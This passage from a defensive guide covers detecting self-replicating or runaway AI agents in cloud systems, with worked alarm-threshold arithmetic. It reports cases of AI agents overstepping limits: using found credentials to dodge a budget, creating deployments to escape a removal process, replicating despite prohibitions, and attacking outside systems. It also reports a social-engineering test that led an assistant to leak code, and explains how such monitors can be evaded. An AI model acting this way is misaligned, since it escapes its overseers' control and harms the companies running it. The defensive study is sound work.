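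The survey also recorded what security staff believe about their own companies rather than measurements. About 99% of respondents said that they use agents in their development pipelines, which suggests that the definition of "agent" was loose or that the respondents were unusually keen on agents. The finding about borrowed identities is more credible than the rest because it fits BlueFlag's account of how coding assistants work. A company can easily check it by having an agent make a harmless change and seeing whose name appears in the log.

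### Keeping a register of agents

An agent register lists a company's approved agents and the instances currently running. Each approved agent's entry gives its owner and purpose, the tools and data it may use, its model and harness, where it may run, and how many instances may run at once. When an instance starts, the platform checks this entry, issues an identifier and a short-lived credential, and adds a record of the instance to the register. The instance then sends a heartbeat at regular intervals. The platform closes the record when the task ends or the heartbeats stop.

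A voluntary register will be incomplete, because a developer in a hurry has little reason to fill it in. Registration works better if an agent can't get a credential without it. Even then, the register won't list an agent that uses a developer's token or one that an intruder brought in, so the company has to compare the register with what is running.

For this comparison, the company needs a second list, compiled without using the register. It can take agent processes from the process records, callers from the logs of model use, connections to model providers from the flow records, and active tokens from the code repositories. It then matches the two lists by identifier, credential, machine and time. Suppose the register has 50 open lines, the other logs point to 53 running instances, and 47 match. Six instances are running without registration, and someone has to find out who started them.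 The three unmatched lines could be instances that crashed, or instances on a machine whose monitoring has failed.

The company should compare the lists as they stood a short time ago. If the slowest log takes 20 minutes to arrive, an instance that started five minutes ago will be in the register but missing from other sources, and the company will waste time investigating it. Comparing the lists as they stood half an hour ago avoids most of these false mismatches but delays the discovery of real ones.

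An agent that copies its whole folder to another machine may also copy its identifier and credential, so the register would show one valid instance while two were running. Source addresses can reveal this. If agent-5f21 sends requests from two machines at the same moment, at least one of them is running a copy or using a stolen credential.

### Where starts go unrecorded

Unused regions are an obvious place to hide machines, and the miner in Microsoft's 2023 case hid machines there. A trail that covers only the company's usual region would not show these machines. AWS customers can collect the logs of all regions and accounts in one place, but they have to set this up.

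Forgotten accounts are harder to cover because nobody knows to include them. A team may have opened one for a trial years ago and paid by card. The finance department's list of payments to cloud providers is a good way to find such accounts. Once investigators get into an AWS account, they can read the past 90 days of its activity, even if nobody ever configured a trail.

Some companies rely on periodic scans that list whatever is running at that moment, but these can miss workloads that start and finish between scans. An hourly scan has a 4 in 60 chance, or about 7%, of detecting a container that starts at a random time and runs for four minutes. Recording creation events avoids this problem because the entry remains after the workload has gone. Flow records can also miss a short-lived machine, because a new machine appears in them only once it has network traffic, according to AWS's *Flow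 logs basics*.

A company can also have a complete record and fail to search the right part of it, as Anthropic did in 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during three security evaluations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts (step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did) from evaluations in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet.

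For that scan, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for transcripts, and the agent missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which independently evaluates AI models. The set included a fourth incident from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's own files for about seven months.

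Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including other kinds of evaluation, training runs and the logs of subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that contained simple signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents again is a useful check, but four are too few to show how many the search might miss.

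Anthropic also tested newer monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They would have missed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this claim as true. A search for connections to public addresses does not depend on the agent's explanation.

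## Setting alarms on creation rates and growth

Once a company collects creation events in one place, it has to decide which of them should wake an engineer. The Sunday alarm used a simple limit on the number of new machines. A company can also compare each identity's activity with its past activity, look for events that have never happened before, or measure how fast a count is growing.

### Four kinds of alarm

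A fixed-threshold alarm goes off when a count reaches a preset number, such as 25 machines in an hour. It works from the first day, the on-call engineer can see at once why it went off, and an intruder can't shift the threshold by slowly changing what looks normal. procomix (2023), in *kql query to find if there is more than 10 resource creation*, asked Microsoft's user forum for such a rule, to find any user who had created more than ten resources in a day. According to the accepted answer, "resource creation" is tricky to define. On Azure, a new virtual machine normally comes with a disk and a network interface, so ten new resources may mean only three or four machines.

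A single alarm threshold rarely suits every identity. Build-runner starts two or three machines a day, while a ticket-sales service might need 200 in an hour when concert tickets go on sale. A threshold low enough to protect build-runner would trigger a false alarm during every such sale.

A baseline per identity avoids this by comparing each account with its own history, but a new account has no history. An agent that receives a new credential for every task also looks new each time, so the company should attach the baseline to the agent's entry in the register. Counts per identity also miss machines added by autoscalers, because the log lists the autoscaler as the creator. The count for the identity stolen in November 2025 would include the miners' 14 autoscaling groups but few or none of their 280 machines.

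Slow growth can also go undetected because the new activity becomes part of the baseline. If an identity's daily starts double every month, today's count is always about 1.4 times the average of the previous 30 days, so an alarm set at three times that average would never go off.

A first-seen rule goes off when a value, such as a region, machine type or creator, appears in the log for the first time. Elastic's *New terms rules* describes how this works in Elastic's security software. The rule treats a value as new only if it has not appeared within a set period, such as the past 30 days. It can combine up to three fields, so build-runner starting a machine in Frankfurt could count as new even if other accounts use Frankfurt every day.

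First-seen rules need only one event, so they can catch the intruder who creates a single machine to read a copied disk. The monitoring vendor Datadog has a rule, *New Amazon EC2 Instance type*, that looks for machine types an AWS account has not used during a seven-day window. It could have caught the DN42 agent's first large machine if the account had never run that type. But a team that uses an unusual machine type once a month would set off a seven-day rule every month. Elastic's rule *First Time AWS CloudFormation Stack Creation* covers the AWS service that builds groups of resources from a template, and Elastic advises users to match the rule's window to how often the activity normally happens.

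First-time events are also common in a company that is changing. Palo Alto Networks' *Unusual resource modification by newly seen IAM user* rates an alert of this kind only "informational", the lowest severity. A first-seen rule would not have raised the Sunday alarm if build-runner had started forty machines of its usual type in its usual region.

A growth rule checks whether a count keeps multiplying. Copies that make further copies multiply, whereas a faulty script that starts ten machines every hour adds the same number each time. A growth rule is therefore the rule that best fits self-replication, and it can go off while the total is still small. It is poor at catching a single jump, such as the miners' 280 machines.

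Burrell's *ML powered detections with Kusto query language in Azure Sentinel* includes an example query that measures growth in sign-in locations. For each user and application, the query counts the distinct locations the user signs in from each day, fits a straight line to 30 days of counts, and flags any line that rises by more than 0.3 locations a day. None of the published rules for machine creation described below measures growth this way.

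### Published rules and their windows

MITRE's strategy for detecting new cloud machines (DET0449) leaves four settings for a company to fill in: the number of machines an account may create in a given time, the locations requests normally come from, the accounts that normally create machines, and the tags a new machine should have. MITRE gives no values for these settings and says that the rate needs tuning where autoscalers run. It also describes a sequence that merits an alarm however few machines are created, in which someone copies several disks in quick succession, then creates a machine and attaches the copies.

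Microsoft's rule for Sentinel, its security monitoring service, compares each identity with its own baseline. In Burrell's version, the query counts the distinct resources each caller successfully created on each of the past 30 days. It then flags callers with a day far outside their usual range, measured between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Daily counts suit slow changes better than fast ones. The query also ignores failed requests, so it would miss trial requests like those the November 2025 miners made.

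Other companies have adapted this rule in very different ways. Managed Sentinel's *Alert 016* advises looking back at least seven days, grades the alert as informational and lists planned migrations as a cause of false alarms. Stellar Cyber's *Rules Contributing to Suspicious Azure Deployment Activity Alert* includes a version from Sigma, a public collection of detection rules. The Sigma rule's title refers to a number of creations, but its query has no count or baseline, so it matches every new machine and every deployment.

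Sentinel also has a broader rule for AWS. According to Microsoft's *Anomalies reference*, the rule learns from 21 days of each account's write calls (requests that change something) and flags an unusually high volume in the last day. A burst of deletions could trigger it as easily as a burst of new machines.

The most detailed published rules come from Palo Alto Networks' Cortex products. The company's *Analytics detection time intervals* defines the training period as the span of past activity from which the software works out a baseline, and the test period as the recent span it compares with that baseline. The company's engineers set some Cortex limits using worldwide statistics on malicious activity rather than the customer's own history.

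Palo Alto Networks' *Allocation of multiple cloud compute resources* covers an identity that creates many machines within an hour. The basic alert is informational, and further conditions raise its severity:

- Low if the activity is unusual for that identity, or if the identity only attempted to create the machines.
- Medium if the project has not had such a volume in the past 30 days, or if the machines have GPUs.
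- High if no project in the company has had such a volume in that time.

Two related Palo Alto Networks rules cover machines that a count would miss. *Abnormal Allocation of compute resources in multiple regions* checks half an hour of activity for an unusual spread of regions. *Suspicious heavy allocation of compute resources* can be triggered by a single machine with many processors or a GPU.

Splunk, which sells software for searching logs, published *Abnormally High Number Of Cloud Instances Launched*, a rule that looks for an unusual number of new machines in an hour. *Baseline Of Cloud Instances Launched* supplies the comparison from 90 days of activity, with separate figures for weekends and for each four-hour block of the day. Forty machines started at 02:40 on a Sunday would therefore be compared with other weekend nights. But the rule compares each user's count with a baseline for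 the whole company, so a user who rarely starts machines would have to exceed what the whole company normally starts before the alarm went off.

| Rule | Training period | Test period |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE: new cloud machines | Company chooses | Company chooses |
| Burrell: resources created per caller | 30 days, including the day tested | 1 day |
| Microsoft: AWS write calls per account | 21 days | 1 day |
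| Palo Alto Networks: many machines from one identity | 30 days | 1 hour |
| Palo Alto Networks: unusual regions | 30 days | 30 minutes |
| Palo Alto Networks: one unusually large machine | 30 days | Single event |
| Splunk: machines per hour (removed) | 90 days | 1 hour |

Splunk has removed this rule from its library because it doesn't work with newer versions of Splunk's software. It also removed an older rule, which counted each user's new AWS machines in ten-minute windows, because that rule "no longer effectively identifies the intended malicious activity", according to Splunk's *Abnormally High AWS Instances Launched by User*. Splunk gives no figures. Anyone who copied the older rule years ago may still be running it.

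The Cortex documentation lists two settings that can stop a working rule from sending alerts. After an alert for many machines, the software suppresses further alerts for the same activity for five days. An engineer who dismisses the alert at ten machines might not get another at a thousand, so it is worth testing whether a rise in severity triggers a new one. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Analytics alerts and Analytics BIOCs* (2024), Cortex also automatically disables alerts from any detector that reaches 5,000 matches in 24 hours, which could happen to a badly tuned rule.

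### How many false alarms a threshold produces

Neither MITRE nor Palo Alto Networks publishes false alarm rates for these rules. A company can estimate the rate for its own threshold, but the result depends heavily on how its ordinary activity varies. The figures in the rest of this section are illustrative.

Suppose an identity creates an average of 4 machines an hour, and the alarm goes off at 12 or more. The simplest model of such counts is the Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently of each other at a constant average rate. It gives the chance of exactly k creations in an hour as

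P(k) = e^(−4) × 4^k / k!

The chances of 12, 13, 14 and so on add up to about 0.0009, or one hour in 1,100. A company with 500 such identities tests 500 × 24 = 12,000 identity-hours a day, so it should expect about 11 false alarms a day.

In a Poisson distribution, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean, which is 4 here. Suppose instead that the counts still average 4 but have a variance of 20. A geometric distribution has this mean and variance if the chance of another creation in the same hour is always 80%, however many have already happened, including none. The chance of at least 12 creations in an hour is then 0.8 multiplied by itself 12 times, or about 0.069. The same 500 identities would produce about 825 false alarms a day, even though they start the same number of machines on average.

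Under the geometric model, the company would have to raise the threshold from 12 to 31 to bring false alarms back down to about 12 a day. An intruder could then start up to 30 machines in an hour through an otherwise idle account without setting off the alarm.

### Why machines start in bursts

Real creation counts are usually closer to the geometric example, because one event often starts many machines. A code change sets off a suite of tests, a deployment replaces every copy of a service, and a scheduled job begins on the hour. Scripts that retry failed requests add to the bursts. The average rate also varies, since most companies start more machines on a weekday morning than on a Sunday night.

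Suppose build jobs arrive independently, one every two hours on average, and each starts 8 machines. The average is still 4 machines an hour, but most hours have none. Two jobs in the same hour start 16 machines, which exceeds the threshold of 12. The chance of two or more jobs in an hour is about 9%, so 500 identities with this pattern would produce roughly 1,080 false alarms a day.

An engineer can check for this by dividing the variance of an identity's past hourly counts by their mean. A result near 1 fits the Poisson model, while the geometric example gives 5 and the build jobs give 8. An even safer method is to skip the model and count how often each possible threshold would have set off an alarm in the past 90 days.

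Counting requests can also remove many bursts. If every machine's record includes its job's identifier, the company can set one alarm on the number of jobs and another on the number of machines per job. The second alarm can be set to fire when one job creates forty machines but not when it creates eight.

Splunk's baseline accounted for burstiness with an exponential distribution, the continuous counterpart of the geometric, and flagged the most extreme 0.5% of it. For an average of 4, the alarm would go off at about 21 machines, well above the 12 in the Poisson example. Even so, Splunk warned that many service accounts would trigger it, and advised users to filter them out and check whether an alert concerned a human. That advice suited detecting an intruder who used a stolen employee account, but following it would exclude build-runner and most AI agents.

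Regular daily and weekly patterns are easier to remove. Microsoft's *Anomaly detection* describes functions that split a series of counts into a repeating pattern, a trend and a remainder, and look for outliers only in the remainder. This can keep a regular Monday-morning rush from triggering an alarm, though an unscheduled load test can still trigger one.

Past incidents can also distort the comparison. In Microsoft's *Detect and analyze anomalies using KQL machine learning capabilities in Azure Monitor*, the function *series_decompose_anomalies()* missed smaller anomalies on 27 and 28 May because it had calculated expected values from all the days, including an extreme value on 15 June. The function has a setting that leaves the latest points out of the training data. To keep one mining attack from making the next look more normal, a company should use this setting to exclude the period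 it is testing, and should remove known incidents from older data.

### Precision and a second condition

Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real problem. In the better case above, the company gets 11 false alarms a day, or about 990 in 90 days. If one real event also sets off the alarm in that time, precision is about 0.1%. The people who answer these alarms will probably stop reading them carefully long before the real one arrives.

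Adding a second condition can help a great deal. Suppose the alarm now also requires a region that the identity has never used, and that 1% of benign bursts and 80% of real ones meet this condition:

| Over 90 days | Count alone | Count and new region |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 990 | 9.9 |
| Expected true alarms | 1 | 0.8 |
| Precision | about 0.1% | about 7% |

At 7% precision, more than nine alarms in ten are still false, but there are now only about 11 alarms in three months, so an engineer can investigate each one properly. Requiring both conditions also brings a one-in-five chance of missing the real event. The company can reduce that risk by logging count-only alarms and waking someone at night only when both conditions hold. The Cortex severity grades allow this.

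The calculation assumes that the two conditions are independent within each group, so that a benign burst large enough to reach the threshold is no more likely than a smaller one to use a new region, and the same holds for real attacks. Planned migrations, which Managed Sentinel lists as a cause of false alarms, break this assumption because they start many machines in a new region at once. If 10% of the large benign bursts used a new region, 99 false alarms would remain and precision would be about 0.8%. Measuring this overlap in past alarms is better than multiplying two separate percentages.

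If bursts caused 825 false alarms a day, the same second condition would still leave about eight a day, and precision would be back to about 0.1%. The company would first have to correct the count for bursts, for example by grouping machines by job.

A rule can also combine weak signals without naming them in advance. Palo Alto Networks' rule *A cloud identity performed multiple unusual activities* compares an hour of activity with a 30-day training period and gives the combination medium severity. This might catch an attacker who starts only a few machines but also changes permissions and reads secrets. It would share the weakness of the multiplication above, since an engineer starting a new project also does many unusual things in the same week.

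### When growth reaches a threshold

If the number of copies keeps doubling, an alarm with a fixed threshold will eventually go off, and the doubling time determines how many copies exist by then. Palisade Research built a public simulator from the replication times and success rates that Air and colleagues measured. The Decoder reports that in this simulation, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, so its result is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

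Going from one copy to 13,000 takes about 13.7 doublings. Twelve hours divided by 13.7 gives a doubling time of about 53 minutes.

Suppose the company's alarm goes off at 25 starts an hour, and that every copy produces a creation event. If d is the doubling time in hours, the number of copies after t hours is

N(t) = 2^(t/d)

and the number started in the past hour is

N(t) − N(t−1) = N(t) × (1 − 2^(−1/d))

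With a doubling time of 53 minutes, about 54% of all copies at any moment are less than an hour old. The alarm therefore goes off at about 46 copies (25 / 0.54), after about 4.9 hours.

A slower replicator might double every day and a half, which is close to the one to two days per round of copying that Zhou and Freeman's measurements on cheap devices suggest. Only about 1.9% of its copies would be less than an hour old, so the same alarm would go off at some 1,300 copies, after about 15 days. Slower growth gives defenders more time, but they would have far more copies to remove when the alarm goes off.

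A longer counting window corrects much of this. At the slower speed, an alarm set at 25 starts a day would go off after about nine days, with 68 copies running. But 25 starts a day is only about one an hour, so a single identity averaging 4 an hour would set off the alarm every day. Such an alarm is practical only where new workloads are normally rare, for instance among agents that are not supposed to start other agents.

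At the faster speed, log delays also matter. If entries take 20 minutes to arrive, the 46 copies will have become about 60 before the alarm goes off, and the number will more than double every hour until somebody acts.

Both calculations assume smooth growth, but real copies appear one at a time and some attempts fail. The calculations also rely on creation events in the cloud audit log, and copies made on existing machines, like those of the Palisade and Toronto agents, don't produce these events. To apply the same arithmetic to those copies, the company has to count agent processes or new inference servers. It also has to count across identities, because 25 copies that each make one request under a different account would not trigger any per-identity rule.

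### Estimating the doubling time from counts

When a count grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line. An engineer can take the natural logarithm of the number of starts in each hour, fit a line to the results, and divide 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) by the line's slope to get the doubling time. Either starts per hour or the total number of copies can be used, because both grow at the same rate.

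Suppose a company records these starts over five hours, roughly what a 53-minute doubling time would produce:

| Hour | Starts | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 13 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 27 | 3.30 |

The least-squares line rises by 0.81 an hour, which gives a doubling time of about 52 minutes. With only the first two hours of data, the estimate would have been 38 minutes. One more start in the second hour would have lowered it to 30 minutes, and one start in each hour would have indicated no growth.

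Small counts are unreliable because chance changes them by a large proportion. Under the Poisson model, a count of 4 typically varies by about half and a count of 100 by about a tenth. If an identity steadily averages 4 starts an hour, its count will at least double from one hour to the next about a fifth of the time. Among 500 such identities, about 100 would appear to be doubling in any given hour even though none of them was growing.

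Requiring two doublings in a row reduces this to about 140 false alarms a day. Also requiring at least 10 starts in the latest hour reduces it to about 10 a day, although bursty activity would raise that number. In the five-hour example, this stricter rule would go off in the fifth hour, at about the same time as the fixed threshold of 25, so a growth rule may add very little when growth is fast.

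A growth alarm can give much earlier warning when growth is slow. If copies double every day and a half and there is hardly any other activity, the daily starts from the third to the seventh day might be 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9. A fit to these counts gives a doubling time of about 30 hours, which is somewhat too short but close enough to justify investigating. Only about 25 copies exist at that point, compared with some 1,300 when the hourly threshold triggers an alarm.

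Counting ordinary machine starts along with the unexpected ones makes growth look slower. If the identity in the five-hour example also started 4 ordinary machines every hour, the counts would be 5, 7, 9, 17 and 31, and the fit would give a doubling time of 92 minutes instead of 52. The engineer should subtract this baseline before taking logarithms. Zero has no logarithm, so if an hour has no starts, combining several hours into one count is usually enough.

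An autoscaler can look like a replicator at first. Suppose a rush of customers makes a service grow from 10 copies to 20, then 40, 58, 60 and 60 in successive hours. The doubling time is one hour for the first two hours, nearly two hours between 40 and 58 copies, and about 20 hours between 58 and 60, after which growth stops. The curve flattens because the service has enough copies for its load or has reached its configured limit. A line fitted to all the points would hide this slowdown, so the fit should cover only the last few intervals and move forward each hour.

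Growth that flattens may still be harmful, because a replicator also levels off when it reaches a quota or runs out of machines it can enter. An autoscaler has a configured maximum that an engineer can look up, so growth past that maximum has some other cause.

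## Telling a runaway deployment from an intended one

The number of new workloads cannot show whether anyone intended to create them. Suppose the company with the Sunday alarm sees forty new pods appear within ten minutes on each of three evenings in one week.

On Monday, concert tickets go on sale, and an autoscaler takes the ticket service from 20 pods to 60. On Tuesday, a script that needs one pod for a nightly report gets stuck in a retry loop and requests another from Kubernetes every 15 seconds, even though every request succeeds. On Wednesday, an engineer tells an agent called release-checker to find out why a new version of the company's software fails its tests. Release-checker runs in one pod and launches three sub-agents, each in its own pod. Each sub-agent launches three more, and each of those launches another three, for a total of 40 pods.

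An engineer can tell these bursts apart by asking six questions:

1. Is the workload in the declared state?
2. Does its lineage lead to an approved change?
3. Is it within its owner's limits?
4. Is its growth levelling off?
5. Is it doing the declared work?
6. Does the owner confirm it through a separate channel?

Software can look up the declared state, the lineage and the limits in seconds if the company keeps those records. Judging growth takes a few more minutes of counting, and checking what the workloads are doing requires data from inside them. Contacting the owner is the last step because the owner may be asleep, but an engineer who sees the count doubling should call the owner immediately.

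### What a yes or a no shows

Many companies keep their declared state as code. An engineer writes a file listing the machines, networks and firewalls the company wants, and a tool such as Terraform sends the provider the requests to create them (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025, *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*). If a workload appears in the file, somebody added it and, in a company that reviews changes, somebody else approved it. The engineer should check the number as well as the name, because a file that lists one report worker does not account for forty. Even a perfect match doesn't show what the workload is doing because, as Yang and colleagues point out, this kind of code describes what the infrastructure consists of but not how it behaves while running.

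A workload missing from the file may still be intended, because engineers can also create resources by typing commands or clicking through a web portal, and neither method updates the file. AI projects may have no list at all. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) reports that in the security firm's recent assessments, application registries and configuration databases for AI generally didn't exist. Without those records, nearly every agent would fail the declared-state question, so the answer wouldn't help distinguish runaway agents from intended ones.

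To check lineage, the engineer follows the job identifier from the pod back to the first request and looks for a ticket or a reviewed code change. Either one shows that someone approved the first step, but not everything that followed. Tuesday's script, for instance, passed review with the bug in it. Lineage is most helpful when an approved job starts many agents on purpose. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes agent-training software that runs each attempt at a task as a separate Kubernetes Job, with many running at once. In a creation log, this could easily look like an agent copying itself until the engineer traces the pods to an approved training job. When the engineer can't trace a pod to an approval, the reason is often that a tool failed to pass on the job identifier or someone made an emergency fix without a ticket, but it can also be that an intruder is using a stolen identity.

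Limits include quotas, the maximum number of copies of a service, and an agent's token budget. A workload that exceeds its limit needs an explanation, even if the limit turns out to be out of date. A workload within its limit may still be unintended, because the limit may be generous or may not measure the relevant activity. *RSIGym* (2026), a paper on an environment in which agents do AI research, describes an agent running on Claude Opus 5 that had a budget for the platform's services, while the researchers paid separately for the model it ran on. The agent found the credentials for that model in its container, wrote scripts to check its budget balance before and after each request, and used the credentials to send requests to about 14 models. Fifteen requests succeeded, at a cost of about six cents, but the balance never changed, so a budget check would have shown the agent within its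 limit. A separate agent monitoring the research agent's actions in real time reported the scripts, and the researchers stopped the run.

Growth that levels off suggests that a service has as many copies as it needs, but the service may instead have reached a capacity limit. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* warns that a loop in Lambda, AWS's service for running functions, can use all of an account's concurrency, meaning the number of functions it can run at the same time. The count would then be flat while the loop ran at full speed and the company's other functions had trouble starting. A plateau is reassuring only if it is at or below the service's declared maximum. Continued growth doesn't prove a fault either, because a service may still need more pods ten minutes into a ticket sale.

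To tell whether a workload is doing its declared work, the engineer needs to know what that work looks like from outside, such as a ticket pod answering customers or a report worker producing a report. For agents, Mandiant advises security teams to ask developers for records of the order in which an agent uses its tools and of sudden changes in the ratio of input to output tokens. Its example of a suspicious order is an agent that reads a database and immediately calls an outside service. Some agents are meant to do exactly that, so the rule has to fit the agent. The absence of declared work can also mislead in the first minute or two, when new pods are still loading.

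When contacting the owner, the engineer should take the phone number from the staff directory, not from a tag on the workload, because whoever created the workload may have written the tag. The engineer should ask whether the owner expected this many copies, not just whether the workload is theirs. On Wednesday evening, the owner of release-checker will confirm that it is theirs but will not say they expected forty copies. A clear no from the right person is nearly conclusive, but company records often name someone who has changed teams.

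An agent's claim that its activity is authorised can't replace confirmation from its owner. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a test in which Mandiant's staff persuaded a company's internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. They gave it an access token for a code repository they controlled, and it copied sensitive code there. If an engineer had asked the assistant whether the copying was authorised, it would presumably have said yes.

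### The same forty pods on three evenings

Suppose the ticket service's declared maximum is 60 pods, and the account that runs the report script may hold 200. Suppose also that the agent register allows release-checker ten instances, including sub-agents, but nothing enforces the limit of ten.

| Question | Autoscaler during a sale | Retry loop | Agent launching sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the declared state? | Yes, with up to 60 pods | No: one worker declared, 40 running | Release-checker is, its 39 sub-agents aren't |
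| Lineage leads to an approved change? | Yes, the autoscaler's settings | Yes, the reviewed script | Yes, the engineer's task |
| Within its owner's limits? | Yes, 60 of 60 | Yes, 40 of 200 | No, 40 of 10 |
| Growth levelling off? | Yes, at the declared maximum | No, four more every minute | No: 3, then 9, then 27 |
| Doing the declared work? | Yes, answering customers | One pod is; 39 have nothing to do | Yes, but many repeat each other's work |
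| Owner confirms? | Yes | No, expected one pod | Wanted the investigation, not forty agents |
| Likely explanation | Intended | Runaway deployment caused by a fault | Runaway deployment caused by an agent |

The retry loop passes the lineage and limits checks, so an engineer who ran only those would leave it running. After 50 minutes it would reach its quota of 200 pods and the count would stay flat, so it would then pass the growth check too.

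The sub-agents are harder to judge, because each one reads code and test results as instructed, and a person did ask for the investigation. The engineer can tell the deployment is a runaway because it exceeds the limit in the register and because of how it is growing. If the register had no limit, the engineer would have only the growth to go on until the owner answered the phone, and the next round would add 81 pods. The same burst would have been fine if the register had allowed forty instances and each had a different test to examine.

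### An agent that deployed itself a second time

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025) gave AI agents an autoscaler's job to see how many copies they would make. Each agent ran as a service on a managed Kubernetes cluster, where it could run commands, mainly through Kubernetes' command-line tool, and read an operations manual. It was instructed to keep its queue length and response time healthy and to take "appropriate measures" if either became unhealthy, with no mention of making copies. The researchers then simulated a rush of requests by raising the reported response time from 50 to 150 milliseconds. Three copies were enough to handle the rush, and the researchers counted any run with more than three as overuse.

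The tests covered 18 models, three of them both with and without a step-by-step reasoning mode, for a total of 21 configurations. Each configuration had ten trials. Agents copied themselves in at least one trial for 18 of the configurations, and in every trial for ten of those. The other three, which used Llama and Qwen models, never did.

Adding copies is the normal response to overload, and the paper's appendix lists it as the goal of the task, so those rates are less alarming than they sound. Overuse is the more useful measure, and it occurred at least once with 14 of the 21 configurations. The Claude models always added exactly two copies, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B overshot every time and added 6.6 on average. OpenAI's GPT-4o overshot in only one trial, but its total of 38 new copies implies that it made at least 20 in that trial. A company that tested such an agent only a few times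 might never see it overshoot.

Some of the overshooting resembles Tuesday's retry loop. New copies take time to start, so the reported load doesn't fall at once, and an agent that doesn't wait adds more. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 8B overshot in five trials instead of seven. In one of these, after a second copy hadn't helped, it reasoned that the copy might not be ready yet and checked before adding another. Ten trials are too few to conclude much from the difference, but the explanation is plausible.

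In two of the runs the paper describes in detail, the agents changed the wrong thing. Qwen3 8B picked the first service in an alphabetical list, which wasn't its own, and scaled it to five copies and then ten. The load on its own service stayed the same.

GPT-4o's mistake is the more important one for detection. In Kubernetes, a deployment is a record that names an image and the number of pods to run from it. The agent tried to scale a deployment that didn't exist, and its service remained unhealthy. It then created a deployment from its own image, named it "new-deployment" and requested three copies. The copies started, but the original service was still overloaded, so the agent had replicated itself without completing its task.

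The agent did not have to break in to replicate, and Zhang and colleagues say that it needed only default privileges in a successful run. An agent that manages its own load must be able to request more pods from Kubernetes, which then fetches the image and starts them, as it would for any engineer. GPT-4o's image contained only the agent program, which called the model over the internet. Its copies therefore left none of the scans, unfamiliar logins or hundred-gigabyte transfers seen in Palisade's experiments. Kubernetes has separate permissions for resizing an existing deployment and creating a new one, so a company can grant the first without the second. The test cluster allowed both, which Zhang and colleagues argue is realistic for individual developers and small teams, though they accept that large companies usually have stricter controls.

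Comparing running workloads with the declared state catches GPT-4o's copies. "New-deployment" would not appear in any approved configuration, so an engineer could spot it after the first pod, long before the number of pods reached any threshold. Checking the image would not have revealed it, because the agent used the approved one. Qwen3 8B's mistake is easier to find through lineage, which would show one service's agent resizing another team's service.

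The researchers also told the agents that they were not permitted to consume or interfere with cluster resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then made copies in two trials instead of nine, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made none. Qwen3 32B, without reasoning, still made copies in nine of ten. The researchers write that the Claude models all complied, but their results show Claude Sonnet 4 still making copies in all ten trials. An engineer checking whether a workload is within its limits should therefore not count a prompt instruction as a limit. When the researchers also threatened the agents with shutdown, o4-mini made copies in three trials instead of two. They read this as a sign of self-preservation, but a difference of one trial could easily be chance.

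A second experiment made escape part of the task. Its results appear in both papers, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, present it as their new test of self-replication. The agent had to keep its service available while an automated process kept removing copies to save resources. Adding copies to the shrinking deployment didn't help for long. Creating a separate deployment that the process didn't touch did, and the researchers counted this as success. Agents managed it in 25 of 210 trials. The table gives the number of trials out of ten for some of the models:

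| Model | Overload: made copies | Overload: too many | Removal: made copies | Removal: separate deployment | Removal: too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| o4-mini | 9 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
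| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Claude models never overshot under overload, but they overshot in most trials when something was removing their copies. Qwen2.5 72B showed the opposite pattern. An agent's good record on one task is therefore poor evidence of how many copies it will make on another.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half of the agents show a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication. If "pronounced" means overuse in at least half of the trials, seven of the 21 configurations meet that standard under overload, and 14 meet it in at least one of the two experiments. The February 2026 report isn't independent confirmation, because it comes from the same laboratory and gives the same figures for the removal test. It covers newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, only in its chapters on other risks. The rates are therefore weak evidence about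 the agents that companies were using in late 2026.

### Fifteen thousand calls from one agent

A runaway deployment can occur without starting any new workloads. Help Net Security describes a case from Mandiant in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour. The loop cost about $50,000 and disrupted ongoing business transactions. Because only one agent was involved, counting new workloads would not have revealed the problem.

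Spread over a full hour, that comes to 250 calls and about $830 a minute, or $3.33 a call. The true rate was higher, since the loop lasted less than an hour. Billing data can take up to a day to arrive, so an alert based on it would probably have gone off long after the loop ended. The table shows what the same loop would cost before anyone saw it, depending on the delay:

| Delay | Calls | Cost |
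|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 250 | $830 |
| 5 minutes | 1,250 | $4,200 |
| 20 minutes | 5,000 | $16,700 |
| 1 day | 360,000 | $1.2 million |

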